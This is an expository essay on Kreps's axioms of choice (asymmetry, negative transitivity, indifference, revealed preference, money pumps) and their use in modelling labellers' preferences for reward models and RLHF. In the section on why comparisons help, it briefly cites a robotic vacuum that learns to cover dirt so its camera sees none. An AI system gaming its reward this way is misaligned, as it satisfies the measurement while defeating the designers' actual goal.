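# Kreps's theory of choice and the modelling of human preferences in learning systems

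## Kreps's book and learning from human comparisons

The theory of choice is a branch of economics and decision theory that studies how a person ranks options. An option can be anything that can be compared with something else, such as a meal, a gamble, a robot's behaviour or a chatbot's answer. The economist David Kreps wrote one of the best-known introductions to the field, *Notes on the Theory of Choice* (1988). He starts from a single relation, "strictly preferred to", and works out what follows if a person's judgements obey a few rules of consistency. Nearly thirty years later, researchers who train machines on human judgements adopted his symbols, and with them some of his assumptions about the person judging. Both subjects deal with a person comparing two options and picking the better one.

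### From a label to a trained system

A labeller is a person who compares options to produce training data. For example, a labeller might see two answers to the question of why bread rises. Answer A explains yeast in three plain sentences. Answer B is longer and confuses yeast with baking soda. The labeller picks A, and the software stores a label recording that A beat B for this question.

Many comparisons have no correct result in this sense. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT in February 2025, and asks which is better. Nobody can look up the answer, as they could the name of a president, so the developer can rely only on the labeller's judgement.

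Turning labels into behaviour takes three steps. The developer first collects many comparisons, each consisting of a question, the answer that won and the answer that lost. The developer then fits a reward model, a function (today usually a neural network) that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. The comparisons contain no scores, so a formula, in most work the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the labeller picks one answer over the other, and the fitting procedure adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If A beat B, A's score tends to rise relative to B's. Finally, the developer adjusts the system itself to produce answers with high scores. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes a standard ingredient of this step, a penalty on the system for moving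 away from a reference version of itself. It also mentions direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that adjusts the system from the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present the procedure as a loop in which the system produces new behaviour, a labeller compares samples of it, the scores change, and the system trains again on the new scores. They point out that the developer fits the reward model to comparisons but then uses it as a target for the system to maximise, and a model that fits the comparisons well may be a poor target.

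Learning from comparisons is useful because a suitable reward can be hard to write down. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may learn to cover the dirt up. In a cancer treatment problem, the designer wants to avoid a patient's death above all else, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so someone has to choose an arbitrary finite figure. A comparison requires much less of the labeller, who only has to judge which of two courses of treatment went better and need not put a number on a death or anything else.

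### What the book contains

Kreps taught the material in *Notes on the Theory of Choice* for several years as a course at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, and meant it as an introduction to the axiomatic method that does not require too much mathematics. The opening chapters cover preference relations, revealed preference (what an observer can infer about preferences from choices) and ordinal utility, which uses numbers only to rank options. Most of the rest concerns uncertainty, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility, utility functions for money, subjective probability and Savage's theory. Kreps then discusses choice over time. The closing chapter covers experimental evidence, including the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes and framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes the result.

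Machine learning has drawn mainly on the opening chapters. An axiom here is a condition that the modeller assumes a person's preferences satisfy. Kreps uses two for strict preference: asymmetry (if x is better than y, then y is not better than x) and negative transitivity (if x is better than y, then any third option is worse than x or better than y, or both). A representation theorem links such conditions to a formula. In the simplest case, with finitely many options, the theorem is that preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if every option can be given a number so that one option is better than another exactly when its number is higher.

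The theorem holds in both directions. If preferences satisfy the axioms, a modeller can write down a utility function without claiming that people have numbers in their heads. Conversely, a modeller who describes a labeller's preferences by a single score per answer has assumed that those preferences are asymmetric and negatively transitive, whether or not the paper mentions it. The theorem also helps in practice, because choices can be observed and utilities cannot. Testing the conditions on choice is the same as testing the model of utility maximisation, according to lecture slides from Columbia University.

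That test requires rather good data. Columbia University's *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes that recommends Kreps's second and third chapters, lists three assumptions behind the basic theorems: the observer sees choices from every possible set of options, the observer sees all the options the person considers best in each set, and the collection of options is finite. Labelling projects rarely come close to meeting the first two. Labellers compare a small fraction of the possible pairs, and a label that names one winner cannot show that the labeller thought both answers equally good.

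Kreps calls the idealised chooser who satisfies the axioms Totrep, for "trade-off talking rational economic person", an acronym he credits to Mike Harrison. The name is useful because it helps distinguish this chooser from real people. Anything proved from the axioms holds for Totrep, but whether a tired labeller on the two-hundredth comparison of the day resembles Totrep is an empirical question.

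### How the notation reached machine learning

The link to Kreps is easiest to trace through the survey by Wirth and colleagues, which covers preference-based reinforcement learning, the older name for much of what people now call learning from human feedback. The options being compared are typically trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as a robot's attempt to cross a room. The survey cites Kreps's book for five shorthand symbols. Two are mirror images of others, which leaves three ideas to define. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) repeats the list three years later and also credits Kreps, but gives one of the symbols a different meaning.

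| Symbol | Wirth and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| x ≻ y | the person strictly prefers x | the person "absolutely" prefers x |
| x ~ y | the person strictly prefers neither | the person cannot single out a better option |
| x ≽ y | the person does not strictly prefer y | the person mildly prefers x |

For Kreps, weak preference includes both strict preference and indifference, so anyone who strictly prefers x to y also weakly prefers x to y. Cao and colleagues treat it as a separate, lukewarm answer, which a labeller gives by entering a value strictly between 0 and 1, other than 0.5. They then object that the experiments of Christiano and colleagues (2017), in which a labeller could answer "left", "right" or "equal", cover only three of Kreps's five relations. On Kreps's definitions, those three answers cover every case, because exactly one of x ≻ y, y ≻ x and x ~ y holds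 for any pair. Graded answers may still be useful, and Cao and colleagues report higher rewards with them on simulated robots, with a program standing in for the human. But graded answers add strength of preference, which Kreps's basic relation does not contain. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024), which extends the framework of Wirth and colleagues, continues the altered usage, keeping the ≻ notation but using "weak preference relations" to mean graded answers.

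Besides borrowing Kreps's symbols, Wirth and colleagues allow for a labeller who makes mistakes, by treating each label as a draw from a probability distribution. They then note that researchers commonly simplify the problem in two ways, by ignoring this randomness and by assuming strict preferences, so that every pair has a winner. Ignoring the randomness returns the problem to Kreps's setting, where a person's preference over a pair is not random. Strict preference is an extra assumption, because Kreps's axioms allow for indifference.

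Wirth and colleagues also move a little too quickly from strict preferences to a ranking. They write that the strictness assumption implies a total order, meaning that for each pair exactly one of the two strict preferences holds. But this condition doesn't guarantee a ranking, because someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x satisfies it and has no best option. They also express the assumption as an equation in which the probability that the labeller prefers x and the probability that the labeller prefers y add up to one. As a statement about labels, the equation rules out very little besides the answer "equal". A labeller who picks x six times in ten satisfies it, as does one who tosses a coin, so every label can be strict even when the preference behind it is not.

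No learning system can satisfy both "x over y" and "y over x". Wirth and colleagues describe the usual way to handle such contradictory labels: the algorithm adds a penalty for each label that the system's behaviour violates and looks for the behaviour with the smallest total. In principle, some labels could weigh more than others, for example those about dangerous trajectories, but the methods in their survey weight all labels equally. Because contradictions only add to the total penalty, the training procedure runs whether or not the labellers resemble Totrep.

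More recent papers state their assumptions about the labeller, but these assumptions differ. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that each individual has a strict ranking over all responses, with no ties. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows "equal" as a third answer and requires both "better" and "equal" to be transitive. When exactly one of the three answers is true of each pair, these requirements are equivalent to Kreps's two axioms. The paper calls them mild but concedes that transitivity may fail in practice.

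Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, adopt Kreps's axioms directly. They define strict preference as an asymmetric and negatively transitive relation and refer the reader to Kreps for the proofs. They cite him under the date 1990, but Vassar College's *David M. Kreps, 1950-* gives that year for his *A Course in Microeconomic Theory*, not the *Notes*. Their first model assumes that the axioms always hold. In the running example, they want to learn how warm a person called Alice likes her home. Sixteen temperatures, from 10 to 25 degrees, make 120 possible pairs, and Alice compares 19 of them. Each answer becomes an inequality: if she prefers 19 degrees to 15, her utility at 19 must exceed her utility at 15. The method then looks for utility functions that satisfy all 19 inequalities and uses them to predict her preferences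 for the other pairs. Later models loosen the assumption. One lets Alice overlook small differences, and others add random error or give her several conflicting utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti leave out preference-based reinforcement learning, but they note that it models preferences with similar techniques, applied to trajectories instead of temperatures.

### Three readings of the same axioms

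A writer who states Kreps's axioms may be making any of three claims, and the literature does not always make clear which. This confusion is older than machine learning. Herfeld, who interviewed Kreps at Stanford, recalls in *Formal Theories of Rational Choice* (2025) that she first realized from Kreps's book that economics contains different variants of rational choice theory, which people rarely distinguish.

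The axioms may be a standard for how people should choose. Huttegger (2014), in *Rational Choice*, a course syllabus built around Kreps's book, calls their notion of rationality thin, meaning that a decision is wrong if it goes against what the decision maker herself values. The standard doesn't determine whether plain answers are better than ornate ones. But a labeller who prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A violates it, so a developer who accepts the standard has a reason to send such labels back.

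They may instead describe how people actually choose, but this requires a further premise. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* states that the normative model can serve factual economics when combined with the hypothesis that people are largely rational. Experiments can count against that hypothesis. Kreps at first offers his models as both standard and description, and he turns to the experimental evidence in his final chapter. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), he was by then arguing that traditional models of rational decision making miss the complexity of how real people make important choices.

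The axioms may instead be a convenience. A developer who wants one number per answer needs some assumption that yields one, and can defend that assumption by its results. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* does this, citing tests with artificial noise and with real human labellers in which the method still worked. These tests are good evidence about the method, but they don't show whether the labellers were consistent, because a robust method is designed to work even when they are not. Lambert is more sceptical of the whole practice and argues that the assumptions about preference built into these tools often do not apply.

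Benavoli and Azzimonti call Alice rational when she satisfies the axioms, and they list a limited ability to tell options apart among the sources of irrationality. This is harmless if "irrational" only means that her choices depart from the model. But the word is easily read as criticism of Alice, which would be odd, since a person who cannot feel a difference of a tenth of a degree has made no mistake.

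The bread question shows why it matters how one treats the axioms. Suppose a labeller picks answer A on Tuesday and answer B from the same pair on Friday. Someone who treats the axioms as a standard will suspect an error on one of the two days. Someone who treats them as a description has a possible counterexample to asymmetry, unless the labeller's taste changed in between. For a developer who only wants a usable score, the two labels roughly cancel out. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) offers a more ordinary explanation, that a person who is almost indifferent between two options may answer differently at different times. In that case the labeller may have been consistent but had no way to answer "about the same" on the form.

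## Consistency in preferences and in choices

Kreps's asymmetry axiom forbids contradictory preferences between two options, while his negative transitivity axiom makes a preference between two options constrain how they compare with any third. Together, the two axioms imply most of what people usually mean by consistent preferences. Most of the serious objections are to negative transitivity.

### The axioms and what follows from them

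With x ≻ y standing for "x is better than y", asymmetry requires that for all x and y:

x ≻ y implies not (y ≻ x)

Negative transitivity requires that for all x, y and z:

x ≻ y implies x ≻ z or z ≻ y

The name comes from an equivalent version, which Benavoli and Azzimonti find clearer: if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. Each version is the contrapositive of the other. The "or" version shows more clearly how much the axiom requires. If a person judges one of sixteen options better than another, the axiom also requires a judgement about each of the other fourteen.

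Three properties follow from the axioms in a few steps.

1. Strict preference is irreflexive, meaning that no option is better than itself. If x ≻ x were true, asymmetry (with x in both places) would make x ≻ x false.
2. Strict preference is transitive. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z. Negative transitivity, applied to x ≻ y with z as the third option, gives x ≻ z or z ≻ y. But asymmetry and y ≻ z rule out z ≻ y, so x ≻ z.
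3. Strict preference is acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences returns to its starting point. If x₁ ≻ x₂, x₂ ≻ x₃ and so on up to xₙ, repeated use of transitivity gives x₁ ≻ xₙ. If xₙ were the same option as x₁, this would contradict irreflexivity.

In *Decision Behavior*, lecture notes that follow Kreps's development, Davies (2007) proves the second property the same way, by assuming that x is not better than z and deriving a contradiction.

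Many economists start from weak preference instead, and assume that it is complete (for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x) and transitive. The two starting points are equivalent, which can be proved by writing out the definition of x ≽ y as "not y ≻ x". Completeness then becomes "not y ≻ x, or not x ≻ y", so the two strict preferences never hold together, which is asymmetry. Transitivity becomes "if not y ≻ x and not z ≻ y, then not z ≻ x", which is negative transitivity with the letters in a different order. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) sets the full correspondence as an exercise and calls it "easy, but incredibly tedious".

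In Kreps's construction, completeness is a much weaker claim than that people can rank any two options, because x ≽ y holds whenever the person does not judge y to be better, even if they have no idea how the two compare. Somebody who never strictly prefers anything to anything satisfies both axioms. Gray, in *The Basic Rationality Postulates*, pairs completeness with asymmetry but words it as a list of three cases: x is better, y is better, or the two are "equally valuable". Since Gray defines "equally valuable" as neither being better, at least one case is true of any relation, and completeness is equivalent to asymmetry only if it requires exactly one to be true.

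### Asymmetry and changing answers

Border thinks that any sensible notion of strict preference must be asymmetric and transitive. This is hard to dispute for one person answering one question at one moment. The difficulty arises when a person answers what the modeller regards as the same question twice and gives different answers.

The wording of the question can have this effect. Davies describes an experiment by Shafir (1993) on a child custody case, in which the majority favoured one parent when asked which parent to award custody and the other when asked which to deny it. A possible explanation is that "award" directs attention to each parent's good features and "deny" to the bad ones, so a parent with more of both is favoured when the question is about awarding custody and disfavoured when it is about denying it.

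The preferences people express also depend on how they are asked. In an experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), which Davies also reports, people chose between pairs of delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. They also stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put the higher price on it only 25% of the time.

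It is less clear that these people violated asymmetry, because the pricing questions compare each payment with cash, not with the other payment. Suppose a person chooses the early payment over the late one, but would sell the early one for $1,100 and the late one for $1,300. The late payment is then as good as $1,300, which is better than $1,100, which is as good as the early payment. The person may prefer the early payment when choosing and the late payment when pricing, or may have a single set of preferences that form a cycle through the cash amounts. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, offers the same two explanations, saying that the results seem to imply either intransitive preferences or a failure of procedure invariance, the assumption that a person's ranking does not depend on how one elicits it. Davies thinks such results call asymmetry into question, and mentions the view that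 people construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever cues are available.

Kreps himself raises the problem of framing. He also discusses the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, but these are less of a threat to the axioms of asymmetry and negative transitivity, because a person can show both patterns of choice between gambles while satisfying both axioms.

A defender of asymmetry can reply that "custody as an award" and "custody as something not denied" are different options, so no one has given contradictory answers about one pair. The trouble is that the same reply can be made to any apparent violation. Border gives the example of a man who eats a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday at the same cafeteria. An economist might count three choices from one menu, or a single choice of a three-day plan. If a whole life is treated as one detailed plan, there is only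 one observation, and almost nothing follows from it. Similarly, a developer who treats each wording of a question as a new pair of options will never find a violation of asymmetry, but cannot use an answer to one wording to predict the answer to another.

The order of presentation raises a similar problem for labels. A labeller who always picks the answer on the left will choose A over B when A is on the left, and B over A when the positions are reversed. These labels seem to record a habit rather than any preference between the answers, and the developer can detect the habit by showing some pairs in both orders.

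Changes over time are easier to accommodate. Kreps's relation describes a person's judgement at one moment, so a person who changes their mind between Tuesday and Friday has two relations, each of which may be asymmetric. Anyone who pools labels from several weeks and fits one score to them is adding the assumption that the relation stayed the same.

### Negative transitivity and two goods

The main objection to negative transitivity does not depend on experimental evidence. Suppose a woman is comparing bundles of two goods, where (10, 10) means ten units of each. She prefers (10, 10) to (9, 9), which is reasonable because it contains more of both. But she cannot say whether (10, 10) is better than (15, 6), which has five more units of the first good and four fewer of the second. She has the same difficulty comparing (15, 6) with (9, 9).

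Negative transitivity requires (15, 6) to be worse than (10, 10) or better than (9, 9). She judges it neither, so she violates the axiom, but she has not contradicted herself. She may be following the rule that one bundle is better than another only if it has at least as much of both goods and more of at least one. This rule is asymmetric and transitive, so it never produces a cycle. Negative transitivity is therefore a stronger requirement than transitivity of strict preference, even when strict preferences are asymmetric. The same can happen with two chatbot answers when one is more accurate and the other is clearer.

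By Kreps's definitions, she counts as indifferent between (15, 6) and both (10, 10) and (9, 9), but not between (10, 10) and (9, 9), so her indifference is not transitive. No utility function represents her preferences either, because it would have to assign (15, 6) the same number as both (10, 10) and (9, 9), which must have different numbers. Border considers completeness and the transitivity of indifference less plausible than the transitivity of strict preference. If we start from strict preference, as Kreps does, both doubts become doubts about negative transitivity.

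Forcing her to choose would not avoid the problem, because her choices could form a cycle even though her preferences do not. Suppose she must name a winner for every pair, and tosses a fair coin for each of the two comparisons she cannot make. She always picks (10, 10) over (9, 9). In one of the four equally likely results of the tosses, she also picks (9, 9) over (15, 6) and (15, 6) over (10, 10), which completes a cycle. Her answers would therefore be cyclic a quarter of the time.

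### The money pump

Gray distinguishes two common arguments for transitivity. One is that it is a conceptual truth, which anybody who understands the word "better" can recognise. Gray objects that it is very hard to know which claims are conceptual truths. The other is the practical argument that people with intransitive preferences can face a certain loss of money.

Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, retell a version by Raiffa (1968) about a Mr Jones comparing three properties. Jones may have used a sensible-looking method, comparing the properties two at a time on cost, space and location, and preferring whichever is better on more of the three. Suppose the properties compare as follows.

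| Property | Cost | Space | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | middle |
| B | middle | best | worst |
| C | worst | middle | best |

A beats B on cost and location, B beats C on cost and space, and C beats A on space and location. The argument that it is irrational to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A has five premises.

1. Jones prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. If somebody offers him a swap for a property he prefers to the one he holds, he accepts.
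3. His strict preferences are strong enough to survive some small fee.
4. He would rather have a property than have the same property and less money.
5. Preferences are irrational if acting on them leads to a certain loss that was avoidable.

Jones starts with A. A trader offers him C for A, then B for C, and he accepts both times. Finally, the trader offers A in exchange for B and a small fee. Since Jones prefers A to B, he pays, and now has A again but less money. Gustafsson (2022) uses this version in *Money-Pump Arguments*, and only the last swap in it costs anything. Raiffa's trader charges a small premium for each swap, and then starts the round again.

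The second premise is the weak point because it assumes that Jones considers each offer in isolation. As Gray says, a clever person would work out what was going on and stop swapping. If Jones knows all three offers in advance, he can reason backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. Holding B, he would pay for A, so if he swaps C for B at the second offer, he will end up with A minus the fee. He prefers C to A, so he should refuse the second offer and keep C. The first offer is then a choice between ending up with C and keeping A, so he accepts it. Jones therefore makes one swap and pays nothing, even though his preferences are cyclic.

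Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that this reasoning stops the standard pump, but constructs another that it cannot stop, using a persistent exploiter. Suppose the trader will make three offers whatever Jones does, each time offering the property that Jones prefers to the one he holds, for a small fee. Jones will accept the third offer, since nothing comes afterwards. Accepting the second offer will therefore leave him one step further round the cycle than refusing it, and each step leads to a property he prefers, so he accepts. The same is true of the first offer. Jones foresees all of this, accepts three times, and ends up with A minus three fees.

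This reply also has a gap, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) try to close in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. To decide on the first offer, Jones has to predict what he would do after refusing it. But refusing is irrational by the same calculation, so he has to trust that he would still choose rationally after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find this implausible, and look for a pump in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series of offers.

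Three choices are enough for such a pump. Jones again holds A. At the first choice, he can pay a small fee to keep A and stop, or go on. At the second, he can take B and stop, or go on. At the third, he chooses between C and A. He would take C at the third choice, which he prefers to A. He can foresee this, so he would take B at the second, because he prefers B to C. He can foresee that too, so he pays the fee at the first, because he prefers A to B even after a small fee. Yet he could have kept A for nothing by going on twice and then choosing A. To rule out going on at the first choice, Jones can suppose that it is rational, work out that it would leave him with B, and conclude that it is not rational after all. He never has to imagine himself as someone who has already made a mistake.

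Another way to escape the pump is to be resolute. Jones could, for instance, plan at the start never to pay for a property he has already owned, and keep to the plan even when he would prefer not to. Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because it applies to individual actions, not whole courses of action. If he is right, someone with cyclic preferences can choose rationally at every step and still lose money, so the fault is presumably in the preferences. This argument is less persuasive against a Jones who happens to be resolute, since he never pays anything and can be criticized only because he would have paid if he were not resolute.

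Some people who reject cyclic preferences are dissatisfied with this style of argument. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that something seems wrong with such preferences but questions why arguments with very unrealistic assumptions should count as good evidence of this. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, goes further and argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. His argument relies on the idea that the importance of a difference need not grow in proportion to its size. Suppose a labeller thinks a two-point gap in accuracy is too small to matter, but a four-point gap matters more than anything else. Three answers have accuracy scores of 90, 88 and 86, and the less accurate ones are clearer. The labeller will prefer the second answer to the first, and the third to the second, because they are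 clearer, but will prefer the first to the third because it is more accurate. These preferences form a cycle, although each is easy to defend.

Even a successful pump does not establish both of Kreps's axioms. Gray points out that it shows only that strict preference should be acyclic. The woman with the two goods has acyclic preferences, and no trader can exploit her as long as she swaps only for bundles she strictly prefers. Bossert and Suzumura reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that people also accept swaps that leave them just as well off. Under this assumption, a pump can exploit any cycle of weak preferences that contains at least one strict preference. They call the absence of such cycles "consistency", a condition that Suzumura introduced in 1976. When weak preference is complete, consistency is equivalent to transitivity. If the woman treats bundles she cannot rank as equally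 good, she will give up (10, 10) for (15, 6), give up (15, 6) for (9, 9), and then pay to get (10, 10) back. But she can avoid this by keeping what she has whenever she is unsure. The pump is therefore a fairly good argument against cycles but a much weaker one for negative transitivity.

Gustafsson is more optimistic in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, which are all axioms of expected utility theory. For continuity, which like independence is an axiom about gambles, he finds only something that is almost a money pump. None of these arguments applies directly to labelling, because a labeller has no goods to trade and doesn't lose anything by giving cyclic answers.

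### Choices from larger sets

An observer sees what people choose and has to infer what they prefer. A choice function c describes a person's choices by giving, for each set S of available options, the subset c(S) that the person would choose. The subset can contain several options if the person thinks them equally good, but it is never empty. A purchase or a ballot reveals only one pick, so it may not show all of c(S). Border suggests asking the person to cross out the options they would not choose, but notes that this is only practical in a laboratory.

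A person with preferences will choose every option in S to which they prefer no other option in S. It is harder to start with a record of choices and find a strict preference that satisfies Kreps's axioms and would have produced those choices. Two conditions named after the economist Amartya Sen are central to this problem. In both, T is a smaller set contained in S.

- Property alpha: if x is in T and the person chooses x from S, then the person also chooses x from T.
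- Property beta: if the person chooses both x and y from T, and chooses y from S, then the person also chooses x from S.

Alpha means that if an answer is best among five, it is still best after some of the other four are removed. Beta means that if two answers are both best in a small set, adding more answers cannot leave only one of them among the best.

Davies describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson (1993) that tests alpha. Sixty people chose between an Emerson microwave oven at $110 and a Panasonic at $180, and 43% chose the Panasonic. Another sixty people chose among these two ovens and a second, similar Panasonic at $200. In this group, 13% chose the $200 oven, and the share choosing the $180 Panasonic rose to 60%. If alpha holds and ties are rare, everyone who picks the $180 oven from three would also pick it from two, so adding a third oven should not raise its share. However,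 the groups were different people, and with sixty in each, a rise of 17 percentage points is suggestive but could still be chance.

Kreps also uses a single condition, which he calls Houthakker's axiom, to replace both. Suppose x and y both belong to S and also to T, which now need not lie inside S. If the person chooses x from S and y from T, then the person must also choose x from T. In other words, if x was good enough to choose when y was available, then x is good enough whenever both are available and y is good enough. According to Border, Houthakker never formulated this axiom, so the name is a mistake. Kreps, who has since changed his terminology, told Border by email that he could not remember why he had made the attribution. Border shows that the condition is equivalent to the most common version of the weak axiom of revealed preference, an idea that goes back to Samuelson in 1938.

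Alpha and beta together imply Houthakker's axiom. If S and T both contain x and y, and the person chooses x from S and y from T, then alpha implies that the person chooses both x and y from {x, y}. Since the person chooses y from T, beta then implies that they choose x from T too. This proof uses the choice from {x, y}, so it only works if the observer has seen that choice.

The main theorem applies when the observer sees what the person chooses from every non-empty finite set of options, and the person always chooses something. The choices then come from a strict preference that is asymmetric and negatively transitive if and only if they satisfy Houthakker's axiom, or equivalently alpha and beta.

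To derive a preference from the choices, let x ≻ y mean that the person chooses only x from {x, y}. Asymmetry follows immediately. For negative transitivity, suppose it fails, so that x is not better than y and y is not better than z, but x is better than z. Then the person chooses y (perhaps with x) from {x, y}, z (perhaps with y) from {y, z}, and only x from {x, z}. The next step is to consider the choice from all three.

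- The person cannot choose z, because alpha would then require choosing z from {x, z}.
- If the person chose y, alpha would make y a choice from {y, z} alongside z, and beta would then make z a choice from all three, which is impossible.
- If the person chose x, alpha would make x a choice from {x, y} alongside y, and beta would then make y a choice from all three, which is also impossible.

So the person chooses nothing, which contradicts the assumption that there is always a choice. The proof uses only sets of two and three options, and both Border and Mark Dean, in his lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, confirm that these sets are enough. For Alice's sixteen temperatures, that means considering 680 sets (120 pairs and 560 triples) instead of all 65,535 non-empty sets.

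A person can pass the test and still make choices that most people would call irrational. Border imagines somebody with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. This person takes $1,001 when the only alternative is $1, and takes $2 when all three amounts are available. These choices satisfy every condition in the theorem.

### Why pairwise labels pass the test

The theorem requires choices from sets of three options, but a labeller who compares two answers at a time chooses only from pairs. Suppose a labeller chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. No asymmetric and negatively transitive preference could produce these choices, because it would have to satisfy a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, and the axioms rule out cycles. Yet the choices satisfy Sen's properties alpha and beta, which apply only when one set contains another, and none of the three pairs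 contains another. The choices also satisfy Houthakker's axiom, in Kreps's sense, because it applies only when two sets share at least two options, and two different pairs share at most one.

If every pair appears only once and no larger sets appear, any answers will satisfy alpha and beta, even those of someone who tosses a coin. Asking the labeller to choose one option from {a, b, c} would expose the problem, because any choice would violate alpha. If the labeller chose a, alpha would require a from {a, c}, where the labeller chose c. Choosing b or c would fail in the same way.

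For pairwise data, the right condition to check is the absence of cycles. If each label is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, a cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. If there are no cycles, some ranking agrees with every label. With finitely many options, at least one has no arrow pointing to it, since otherwise one could follow the arrows backwards until an option repeated, which would make a cycle. That option goes at the top of the ranking, and repeating this step with the remaining options gives the rest of the order. This condition is close to the one Houthakker proposed in 1950. Bossert and Suzumura describe how he strengthened Samuelson's axiom to cover chains of choices, and Border states the result, now called the strong axiom of revealed preference, as a ban on cycles.

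The test also depends on treating each label as a strict preference. Dean's notes show that if indifference is possible and the observer sees only one pick per set, no data can count against the theory, because a person who is indifferent between everything could have made any choices. Ruling out indifference solves this problem, but then, in the notes' example, a buyer who does not care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle would count as irrational for sometimes buying one and sometimes the other. When the labels include "equal", one can instead look for cycles that contain at least one strict preference, treating "equal" as an arrow in both directions. These same cycles make a money pump possible when people accept swaps between equally good options.

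Alpha and beta still interest theorists who are not testing data. Border explains that Arrow, Plott and Sen were partly concerned with procedures for group decisions, where it is reasonable to ask what a procedure would choose from any set of options, even one that never comes up. He notes that theorems that assume a choice from every set are useless to someone who has only a finite record of choices.

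The absence of cycles in a labeller's answers is stronger or weaker evidence of consistency depending on which pairs the labeller compared. When a labeller compares every pair among three options, two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic, so random answers avoid a cycle three times out of four. With sixteen options, fifteen comparisons can connect all of them without forming a loop, and then no set of answers could contain a cycle. In the simplest labelling projects, each question comes with two answers and one label. Each answer is compared only with the other answer to the same question, so the labels cannot form a cycle, however careless the labeller is.

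## Indifference, incomparability and differences too small to notice

Kreps defines indifference, written x ~ y, as strictly preferring neither x to y nor y to x, whatever the reason. This works under his two axioms, because indifferent options are then interchangeable in every comparison. But people sometimes lack a preference for reasons other than valuing the options equally, and negative transitivity can then fail.

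### Classes of equally good options

Under asymmetry and negative transitivity, indifference has three properties in common with equality between numbers.

1. It is reflexive, meaning that every option is indifferent to itself. Strict preference is irreflexive, so x ≻ x is false, and x ~ x requires nothing more.
2. It is symmetric: if x ~ y, then y ~ x. The definition rules out a preference in both directions, so it makes no difference which option comes first.
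3. It is transitive: if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z. Suppose instead that x ≻ z. Negative transitivity, with y as the third option, gives x ≻ y or y ≻ z, and both are false. If z ≻ x, it gives z ≻ y or y ≻ x, which are false too. So the person prefers neither x nor z.

Symmetry needs no axiom at all, and reflexivity needs only asymmetry. Transitivity depends entirely on negative transitivity.

Mathematicians call a relation with these three properties an equivalence relation. It sorts the options into classes, so that each option belongs to exactly one class and a person is indifferent between all the members of a class. Members of a class are interchangeable in comparisons with other options. If x ~ y and y ≻ z, then negative transitivity gives y ≻ x or x ≻ z, and the first is false because x ~ y, so x ≻ z. For example, if Alice finds 18 and 20 degrees equally comfortable and prefers 20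 degrees to 14, she must also prefer 18 to 14. When the options are bundles of goods, economists draw the classes as indifference curves. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) traces both the classes and the curves to the assumption that indifference is transitive, which he then drops.

### Three reasons for having no preference

A labeller may have no preference between two answers for any of three reasons. She may have judged them equally good. She may be unable to compare them, perhaps because one is more accurate and the other more tactful. Or one may be better in a way she cares about, but by too little for her to notice.

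Border distinguishes indifference from incomparability with an example about holidays. Offered a trip to Cork in Ireland or Ayr in Scotland, he may have no feeling that would help him choose. He does not count this as indifference, which he regards as a felt relation between the two places. Kreps's notation uses Cork ~ Ayr for both indifference and incomparability.

The same ambiguity arises when people choose from larger sets. Suppose Alice selects both x and y from a set of products. Benavoli and Azzimonti give two interpretations. The traditional one is that she considers each at least as good as everything else in the set, and so is indifferent between them. The more general one is that x and y are incomparable for her, and that she considers nothing in the set better than either.

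People made to choose a single option may not prefer it to the others. The economist Murray Rothbard claimed that every choice reveals a preference, so a person who was indifferent could not choose. *Choice and Indifference* (2010) replies with the case of a mother who can rescue only one of her two drowning sons. She may love them equally and still rescue one, because she prefers either rescue to losing both. The reply seems right, and it also applies to a labeller who must pick one option and may do so only to finish the task.

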